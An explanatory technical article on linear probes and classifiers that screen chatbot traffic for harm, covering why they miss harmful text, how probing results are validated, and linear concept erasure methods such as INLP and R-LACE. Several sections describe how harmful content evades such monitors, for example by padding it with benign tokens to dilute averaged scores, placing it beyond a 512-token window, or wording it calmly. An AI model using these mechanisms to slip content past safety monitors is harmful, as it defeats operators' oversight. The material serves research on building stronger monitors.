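# Linear concept erasure and probing for blind spots in content classifiers

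## What a linear content classifier is and how it can miss harm

A content classifier labels text as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what users ask or what the model replies. Some classifiers are large language models that generate a verdict as text. In many others, a neural network turns the text into a vector of numbers, and a short rule, often a single weighted sum, turns that vector into a verdict. The vector is the text's *representation*, meaning the numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer.

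A linear classifier can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from the representation. To find out what that information is, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of the text from its representation. They also use linear concept erasure, which edits representations so that no linear classifier can predict the property, and then check what the edit changes.

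### Two shallow designs

One design puts the rule on top of a text encoder, a network that only turns text into a representation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) introduces LeanGuard, a classifier built this way. An encoder with 395 million parameters produces one vector for a prompt and its reply, and three linear rules ("heads") use that vector to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply complied. Na trained the encoder along with the heads. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors from a frozen OpenAI embedding model and trains only a head, which is a small network rather than a single weighted sum. The Singapore government runs LionGuard 2 on its internal systems.

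The other design needs no separate encoder because it uses the vectors that the language model answering the user already computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on those vectors without changing the model. In the simplest version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe scores each token's vector at one middle layer and averages the scores. If the average passes a threshold, the operator can step in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to a model's replies while the model is still producing them.

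Linear classifiers are appealing mainly because they add little to the cost of running a model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that a filter as capable as the model it guards could double the cost. A linear probe adds one dot product per token because it reuses vectors the model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probes, which are slightly more elaborate than a weighted sum, need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar quality.

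A linear classifier also needs relatively few labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 prompts to train probes that detect harmful requests. Tan and colleagues used about 26,000 texts and can retrain their classifier head in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

It is less clear that a language model's internal vectors contain more information about harm than a good encoder's do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with a classifier trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples, and the probes only matched it. This evidence suggests that the main reason to use probes is that they cost less.

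### The linear score

Write *x* for the representation, a list of *d* numbers. Training produces a list of *d* weights, *w*, and an offset, *b*. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and the classifier flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. LeanGuard's heads compute one such score per label and pick the higher. With two labels, that amounts to comparing the difference of the two scores with zero, so it is the same rule.

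All the points with a given score lie on a flat surface, and *w* is perpendicular to it. Suppose now that some change to the text moves its representation from *x* to *x* + *v*. The new score is

w·(x + v) + b = (w·x + b) + w·v.

If *v* is perpendicular to *w*, then w·v = 0 and adding *v* doesn't change the score, however long *v* is. Take w = (2, 1, 0) and b = −3. The point (1, 2, 5) scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the distant point (0, 4, −7) also scores 0 + 4 − 3 = 1. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a vector can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing its score.

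This affects real models. Tsatsos applied probes, unchanged, to models made by further training the original ones: chat models from the original developers and reasoning models from DeepSeek. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Part of the turn was probably in directions perpendicular to *w*, though Tsatsos calls this reading exploratory. A monitor that ignores perpendicular directions is unaffected by such changes, but it can also miss harm when a text's harmfulness shows up mostly in those directions.

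### Concepts, surface cues and blind spots

A *concept* is any labelled property of inputs, such as "asks about weapons" or "has the form of an instruction". Harm is the concept that the classifier should track, but other concepts correlate with it in the training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data.

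The inequality alone is too broad, because "asks how to build a bomb" satisfies it just as "contains the word *bomb*" does. A *surface cue* must also accompany harm in the training data without being what makes a text harmful. Alarming words are the standard example. The test set XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so the word "kill" appears in both questions and doesn't help tell them apart.

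*UNMASK* distinguishes the cues available in the data from the cues a trained classifier relies on, which may be only some of them. A classifier *uses* a concept if changing only that concept changes the output. A *blind spot* is a kind of harmful input that a classifier systematically misses. If a classifier relies on alarming words, calmly worded harmful requests are likely to be a blind spot.

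### Four reasons for a miss

Harmful text can get past a linear classifier in four ways, and the repair depends on which of them is at work.

The representation may lack the information needed to detect harm. LeanGuard takes in at most 512 tokens, so it never processes a harmful request placed after a long harmless article. Networks also lose information from layer to layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that key attributes sometimes disappear towards the last layer, and that a classifier using all layers does significantly better on the groups of inputs with the worst performance. Retraining the head on the same vectors cannot recover missing information, which requires a longer input window, another layer or another encoder.

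The information may also be present but not *linearly readable*. A concept is linearly readable if some linear classifier predicts it from the representation better than a constant guess does, on data not used for training. For example, of four remarks about a drowning man, "I will hurt him" and "I will not save him" are threats, while "I will save him" and "I will not hurt him" are harmless. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, where the first is +1 for *hurt* and −1 for *save*, and the second is +1 for *will* and −1 for *will not*. The threats are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless remarks are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any *w*, the scores of the two threats add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two harmless remarks, so no threshold can have both threats above it and both harmless remarks below it. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, settles on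 w = 0 when trained on equal numbers of the four remarks, so it gives them all the same score.

Retraining a linear head does not help in this case, but a head that multiplies the two coordinates can separate the classes, because the product is +1 for both threats and −1 for both harmless remarks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends linear probes with polynomial terms on the same vectors and lets the operator evaluate more of these terms for inputs that are hard to assess.

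A concept can also be linearly readable while the classifier gives it no weight. Suppose nearly every harmful request in the training data is a blunt command. Training may then put all the weight on the command form, so the classifier misses a polite question about making a weapon even though the topic is linearly readable. This is the case that retraining the head alone can fix.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed as much on online comments. They trained a text encoder with a linear head to label comments as toxic or neutral, and sorted the test comments into 16 overlapping groups by label and by the identity mentioned (Christian, Muslim, female and so on). Average accuracy was 92.1%, but accuracy on the worst group was 55.6%. They then discarded the head and fitted a new one to the same encoder's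 vectors, on data that balanced the groups. The worst group rose to 70.1%, and the average fell to 87.2%. Some of what the old head lacked had been readable all along. (Worst-group accuracy counts neutral comments wrongly flagged as well as toxic ones missed, so the gain is not purely a gain in detection.)

Researchers disagree about how much this repair fixes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing groups but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

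Finally, harmful content may raise the classifier's score but leave it below the threshold. This happens easily when the score is an average over tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores +5, each other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. Forty harmful tokens among 160 others average +0.2, so the classifier flags the text. The same forty among 1,960 others average −0.88, so it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues met this problem with long prompts and got better results by using the highest value of a running average over the tokens, without changing the weights. Lowering the threshold also avoids retraining, but it causes more false alarms. Retraining the head on examples of the missed kind may also raise their scores, if a linear rule can distinguish them from harmless text.

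Thresholds are most likely to fail when the inputs change. Test data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source and style as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different one. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and set the threshold to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, a benchmark that other researchers built using a different method, the same threshold caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model, because those prompts received lower scores.

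These causes can be hard to tell apart from a classifier's score alone. Tan and colleagues trained the same head on vectors from six encoders and tested each version on Tamil text. They report F1, a combined measure of how many harmful texts a classifier catches and how many of its flags are correct, with 100 as a perfect result. The head scored 66.6 with the OpenAI encoder and 3.8 with one of Cohere's. The Cohere encoder may lose the meaning of Tamil text, or keep it in a form that this head cannot read. It may also represent harm in Tamil in a readable form, but along a direction to which training gave no weight because the training data contained almost no Tamil. Fitting a new head to labelled Tamil text would at least test this last explanation.

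### Measuring how much a classifier misses

Reports on these classifiers mostly use two metrics. *AUC*, also written AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold. *Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of harmful inputs the classifier catches when the operator sets the threshold to flag, say, 1% of harmless inputs.

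The two can change by very different amounts. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and those of harmful inputs follow N(3, 1). The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). If the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless inputs score above it, it is 2.33, and 75% of harmful inputs exceed it.

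If a disguise lowers every harmful score by 1, AUC falls to Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, which still looks good. But recall falls from 75% to 37%, so the classifier misses about 630 of every 1,000 harmful inputs instead of 250. To restore recall to 75%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.33 and accept false alarms on 9% of harmless inputs.

AUC is a lenient measure because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag much ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it unreliable at low false-positive rates, and measure the area only between rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

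Real classifiers show the same gap. Na found that a single linear projection of LeanGuard's representation separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.926. Under the normal model above, that AUC would correspond to a recall of about 39% at a 1% false-positive rate. LeanGuard's measured recall was 44.8%, but that was for its full output, not the projection. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate on the test datasets, it caught 43% of the cases it should have caught, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%.

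If harmless and harmful scores all shift by the same amount, AUC stays the same, while inputs of both kinds cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured something close to this. They kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18, and a published set of AUC-based criteria for spotting outdated probes flagged none of them.

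## Measuring whether a concept can be read with a linear probe

To test whether a concept is linearly readable, researchers train a linear probe for it and score the probe on held-out inputs. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept, so most of the work is ruling those reasons out.

### The procedure

Researchers first label inputs for the concept. For "asks about weapons", they need texts that ask about weapons and texts that don't. If the second group consists of cooking questions, the probe may respond to any difference between the two groups, including length and tone.

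They then run each text through the network and save its vectors. The network produces one vector per token at every layer, so they must choose a position and a layer. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of probes for malicious prompts, uses the last token of the user's message. This choice can change the result a lot. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified 43% of prompts correctly at that position and 65% at the last token before the model's reply. On another dataset, llmail, it classified 71% correctly at the last token of the user's message and 29% at the last token before the reply.

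Picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the concept is unreadable at all of them, and the test set has 100 examples, half from each class. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60%. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on AI agents that can decline to act, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. Tsatsos does the same, and for Llama-3.1-8B the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 across eight repetitions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through each network.

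When researchers fit the probe by logistic regression, they usually add a penalty on large weights. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))).

The sum is small when every example is far from the boundary on the correct side. The first term keeps the weights small, and a smaller C gives it more influence. Before fitting, Tsatsos subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate. The means and standard deviations must be computed from the training examples alone, because otherwise information from the test set affects how the probe is fitted.

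### Why training accuracy means nothing in high dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. If no vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear probe can separate the prompts perfectly, even if the researcher labelled them by tossing a coin. This is because giving each prompt a chosen score means solving 400 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights, and under that condition a solution always exists.

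For example, with the points (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights (1, −2) give scores of +1 and −1, the weights (−1, 2) give −1 and +1, and the weights (1, 0) give +1 for both.

Cover's theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, gives the exact count. For *m* points in general position in *n* dimensions (meaning that any *n* or fewer of them are linearly independent), the number of labellings that a linear rule without an offset can produce is

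2 · Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ C(m−1, k),

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from m − 1. When *m* is at most *n*, the sum is 2ᵐ⁻¹, so the rule can produce all 2ᵐ labellings. When m = 2n, it can produce exactly half of them. With 4,096 dimensions, a set of 8,192 randomly labelled prompts would still be separable half the time.

Penalising large weights or using fewer dimensions limits overfitting. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and 2,048 numbers per vector, and kept only the 16 directions in which the vectors varied most. Even with these measures, evidence that a probe can read a concept has to come from its accuracy on held-out data, not on training data.

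### What the held-out score estimates

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the general quantity behind such a score. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Given a representation *x*, a predictor *f* assigns a probability f[x](y) to each label *y*. Given no input, written ∅, it assigns fixed probabilities. The lowest average penalty that the family can reach is

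H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

and the *V-information* is the reduction in penalty that the representation makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

For a concept present in half of the inputs, the best constant guess has an average penalty of 1 bit. If a linear probe's average penalty on held-out data is 0.3 bits, then the linear V-information is at least 0.7 bits, apart from sampling error. It may be higher, because another linear classifier could do better. A concept is linearly readable when its linear V-information is above zero.

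The amount of V-information depends on which predictors V contains. For the four remarks about the drowning man, the linear V-information about whether a remark is a threat is zero. If V also includes classifiers that multiply the two coordinates, it is one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but almost none that an ordinary reader can use. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no processing can add Shannon information, which is the case where V contains every possible predictor. Similarly, a concept may be linearly readable at layer 20 of a network but not at layer 5.

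Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating V-information from a sample. This error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family of probes, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

### Random labels and description length

A probe can do well on held-out data by memorising words that also occurred in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word has the same random tag wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

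A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, where the tags are arbitrary. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on arbitrary tags. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised it to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

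Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task barely resembles language, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a randomly initialised model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the representation and partly on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity is better suited to comparing probes on one representation than to comparing representations.

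When probing whole prompts, researchers more often shuffle the training labels and repeat the procedure. Shuffling leaves no word-to-tag rule to memorise, so accuracy should fall to chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which probes for ten emotions, accuracy fell to 10.6%, against a chance level of 10.0%. A score well above chance would suggest a flaw in the procedure, such as using the test data to choose the layer. This check can't show whether the real labels coincide with surface cues.

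Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they retrain after every block. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

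L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose 1,000 prompts are labeled for a yes-or-no concept, with blocks ending at 100, 500 and 1,000, and a probe trained on the first 100 examples reduces the length of each further label to 0.3 bits. The total is 100 + 120 + 150 = 370 bits. If a probe for a second concept needs 500 examples to get that good and is no better than guessing before then, the total is 100 + 400 + 150 = 650 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first concept is much easier to learn from the representation, which matters for classifiers trained on a few hundred prompts.

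Voita and Titov found that accuracy on ELMo's lowest layer was higher for a control task with random tags (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). Code length gave the opposite ranking, because the real tags had a shorter code (173,000 bits) than the random ones (302,000 bits). Across ten probe designs on that layer, the ranking by accuracy was wrong for eight, and the ranking by code length was correct for all ten.

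### The text-only baseline

A probe may also succeed because the two classes use different words, in which case a classifier that sees only the text would do about as well. The usual *text-only baseline* is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted so that words found in most texts count less. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only if it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common class.

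A representation is computed from the text, so it can't contain anything about the input that the text lacks. The word-count baseline tests whether simple counting would have been enough to identify the concept. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the best linear probe identified the emotion in 63.6% of texts and the word-count classifier in 54.6%. The probe is about 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the word-count classifier. A probe on the network's input embeddings, before any layer has processed them, scored 54.5%, so the later layers do improve the probe's accuracy.

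How much a probe improves on word counts varies with the concept. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe at detecting flattering or overly agreeable replies from the model Gemma. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a much larger difference for sentiment, with an AUC of 0.97 from representations and 0.83 from word counts, because word counts don't capture the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". For harmful requests, Tsatsos found that the difference depends heavily on the test set.

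A probe has to be compared with a strong baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so training the baseline on too few examples makes any probe look better. Tsatsos tried baselines that used single words, word pairs, short character sequences or text length, and compared the probes with the best one, which used character sequences.

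Even if a probe on the representation and a classifier on word counts score equally well, the representation may still add information, because the two may make different mistakes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a more exact quantity, the usable information a representation provides beyond some other variable. If that variable is word counts, a researcher can estimate this quantity by comparing the performance of a classifier given both the representation and the counts with that of one given only the counts.

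### Holding out prompt types and datasets

Most studies shuffle all their examples and set some aside for testing, which leaves examples in the training set that closely resemble the test examples. To avoid this, Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, and tested each probe on the one group left out of its training set. Any two training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight results are not independent, and Tsatsos warns that the reported confidence intervals are too narrow.

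Fomin used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total and held out whole datasets for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes reached an AUC of 0.996 when Fomin mixed the datasets before splitting them, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset absent from training. This drop did not appear on the official test sets, where the AUC was 0.997, because they came from the same sources as the training data. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

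The gap probably arises because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Several of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them gives away the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's source with up to 96.6% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets were not its only cause. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar drop with 29 datasets, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best type of probe.

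### Mapping harm categories

To map how a model represents different kinds of harm, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories, including weapons, employment scams and racial hate. For each category, they used vectors from the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare ten harmful prompts with ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data, with little difference between categories.

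That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A tenth of 20 prompts is only two, so the test was presumably scored by token rather than by prompt, and tokens from the same prompt may have been in both the training and test data. The harmless examples were also easy to tell from the harmful ones by topic. For a harder test, Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, and ran them on 100 prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes also responded to alarming words in harmless contexts. In a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and "other cooking weapons", the word "weapon" scored 0.92 out of 1.

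Shah and colleagues then asked how many independent directions the 55 weight vectors span. They stacked the vectors into a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and defined the *effective rank* as the smallest *m* for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

It was 1 in every layer but one. The first term's share of the total is a weighted average of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a probe's weights and the dominant direction. A share of 0.95 corresponds to a typical angle of at most 13°, so the 55 probes were nearly copies of one another. The words they responded to most strongly are consistent with this. Nine of the top ten words for the "weapon" probe at layer 16, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", were also in the top ten for the "data theft" probe at layer 19.

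Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank subspace. But every probe used Alpaca instructions as its harmless class, so the shared direction may partly reflect how the harmful prompts differ from Alpaca in style. A single direction also doesn't contain all the information that separates the classes, since new probes still averaged about 87% accuracy after the team removed each original probe's direction from the vectors.

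In a 2026 exploratory analysis of the open model Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, the directions for seven harm categories stayed distinct throughout training. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs or weapons were close together, and the one for privacy violations was furthest from the rest. The analysis covered 39 copies of the model saved at different stages of training, with 1,000 training prompts per category and Alpaca again as the harmless class. The probe for each category was the direction from the average harmless vector to the average harmful one at layer 15. The Llama study used a different number of prompts, different vectors and a different way of computing the directions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

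The Olmo analysis also shows how much a high score can depend on word choice. AUC was above 0.9 even for a nearly untrained model, which can't have learned what harm is. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUC at these early stages fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose with further training. In another test, which paired harmful prompts from other datasets with harmless versions that kept the same structure, AUC for the untrained model was about 0.5 to 0.7. If the harmless versions were also paraphrased, early scores went back up because the difference in phrasing gave the probe a new cue.

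### What a map says about blind spots

If no linear probe can distinguish a category of harmful text from harmless text, a linear classifier on the same vectors can't reliably do so either, and the category is a likely blind spot. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers need to rule out a shortage of examples. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. Researchers also need to try other layers and token positions, although a classifier already in use uses only those its developers chose.

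A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, studied gender bias in word representations from the language model BERT after applying a linear erasure method. The accuracy of a linear probe for the bias fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly below chance. But the correlation between a word's bias and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

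A deployed classifier can miss a category that a linear probe can read if the classifier gives the relevant direction no weight or if its threshold is too strict.

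## Removing a concept: nullspace projection, adversarial erasure and LEACE

A probe's weights give one direction that predicts a concept. Deleting that direction from the vectors often leaves the concept predictable, as Shah and colleagues found with their harm probes. Linear erasure aims more strictly to ensure that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. A concept that meets this condition is called *linearly guarded*.

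Researchers developed these methods mainly to remove gender from representations of words and texts, so most of the experiments concern gender. The same mathematics applies to removing a surface cue, such as whether a request is phrased as a command.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Write *Q* for the matrix that edits the vectors. For a concept with two classes, the algorithm is:

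1. Start with Q = I, the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the edited vectors Qx, and call its weights *w*.
3. If the classifier does no better on held-out data than always guessing the more common class, stop and return *Q*.
4. Otherwise replace *Q* with (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²)Q and go back to step 2.

The matrix in step 4 subtracts from a vector its component along *w*:

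(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²) x = x − (w·x/‖w‖²) w.

The result is perpendicular to *w*, so the classifier from step 2 gives every input the same score. The vectors for which w·x = 0 form the *nullspace* of *w*, which gives the method its name. For a concept with *k* classes, the classifier has a matrix *A* with one row of weights per class. The projection is I − A⁺A, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A* (a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix), and each round removes up to *k* directions.

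Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the weights from different rounds are perpendicular, so *n* rounds on a two-class concept remove *n* directions. The stopping rule needs held-out data because a linear classifier can fit even random labels in high dimensions. In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance.

INLP often used many rounds. It used 35 to remove gender associations from GloVe, a table of word vectors, and the accuracy of a linear classifier separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. To remove gender from short biographies, it used 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors and 300 on vectors from BERT. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP on GloVe lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus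 "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

A concept that can't be predicted across a whole dataset may still be predictable within part of it. For example, gender might still be predictable among nurses' biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. The same precaution makes sense for content classifiers, since the command form might still be predictable among harmful prompts.

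A two-dimensional example shows what a round does. Suppose a concept splits the inputs into two equally common classes. Within each class the vectors follow a normal distribution, with mean (1, 0) for one class and (−1, 0) for the other, and both classes have the covariance matrix

S = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

The class means differ only in the first coordinate. The best linear classifier still uses both coordinates, because its weights are proportional to S⁻¹ times the difference between the means, which gives (1, −0.6). The second coordinate can't separate the classes alone, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.6x₂ cancels part of that noise. The score x₁ − 0.6x₂ has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64. Its accuracy is Φ(1/0.8) = 89.4%, compared with Φ(1) = 84.1% for the first coordinate alone.

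INLP removes the direction (1, −0.6), leaving only each vector's component along (0.6, 1). A new classifier can therefore use only the score 0.6x₁ + x₂, which has means of ±0.6 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.72 + 1 = 2.08. Its accuracy is Φ(0.6/√2.08) = 66.1%. A second round removes that direction too and sends every input to (0, 0), which guards the concept but destroys all other information.

### Erasure as a game

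INLP trains a classifier first and then picks the projection that disables it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimise the two together. They fix the number *k* of directions to remove and solve

min over θ, max over Q, of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·Qxᵢ),

where *θ* is the predictor's weight vector, yᵢ is the concept label of input *i*, ℓ is the loss, and *Q* ranges over the orthogonal projections that remove *k* directions. This is a minimax game, in which one player picks weights to lower the loss and the other picks a projection to raise it. To limit the damage, *k* should be the smallest number that makes the concept unpredictable.

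With squared error, the game has an exact solution. If the vectors and labels have mean zero, the best *Q* removes the single direction Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is the covariance between the vectors and the labels. The predictor can then do no better than predicting a constant.

Logistic regression has no such formula, and the optimisation is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, averaging the projections onto the two axes gives ½I, which halves every vector. *R-LACE*, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, avoids this problem by allowing all such averages. In *d* dimensions, these are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to *d* − *k*.

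R-LACE alternates between gradient steps on *θ* that lower the loss and gradient steps on *Q* that raise it. After each step on *Q*, it restores the constraint by subtracting the same constant from every eigenvalue and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. The constant is chosen so that the clipped eigenvalues sum to the required total. At the end, R-LACE keeps the d − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which yields a true projection.

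The alternating steps don't always converge, so Ravfogel and colleagues periodically froze *Q*, trained a new predictor on the edited vectors, and stopped once that predictor did no better on development data than guessing the majority class.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" compares how well R-LACE and INLP remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies, compressed to 300 dimensions. After each edit, a linear classifier for profession was refitted to measure how much other information had survived. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

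| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

R-LACE removed linearly readable gender with one direction, while INLP needed about 100. Removing 100 directions lowered profession accuracy by 1.9 points with R-LACE and 7.2 with INLP, so the number of directions doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. INLP's directions all come from classifiers for gender, which is correlated with profession, and this may be why removing them also removed more information about profession.

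*Mean projection* removes one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection removes linear separability and affects the rest of the space less than INLP does.

### Why INLP removes so many directions

Write *δ* for the difference between the two class means. After INLP removes a classifier's weights *w*, the difference between the means is

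δ − (w·δ/‖w‖²) w.

The remaining difference is zero only if *w* and *δ* point along the same line. Otherwise its length is ‖δ‖ sin φ, where φ is the angle between them. In the two-dimensional example, δ = (2, 0) and w = (1, −0.6), the angle is 31°, and one round shortens the difference from 2 to 1.03. Removing (1, 0) instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes.

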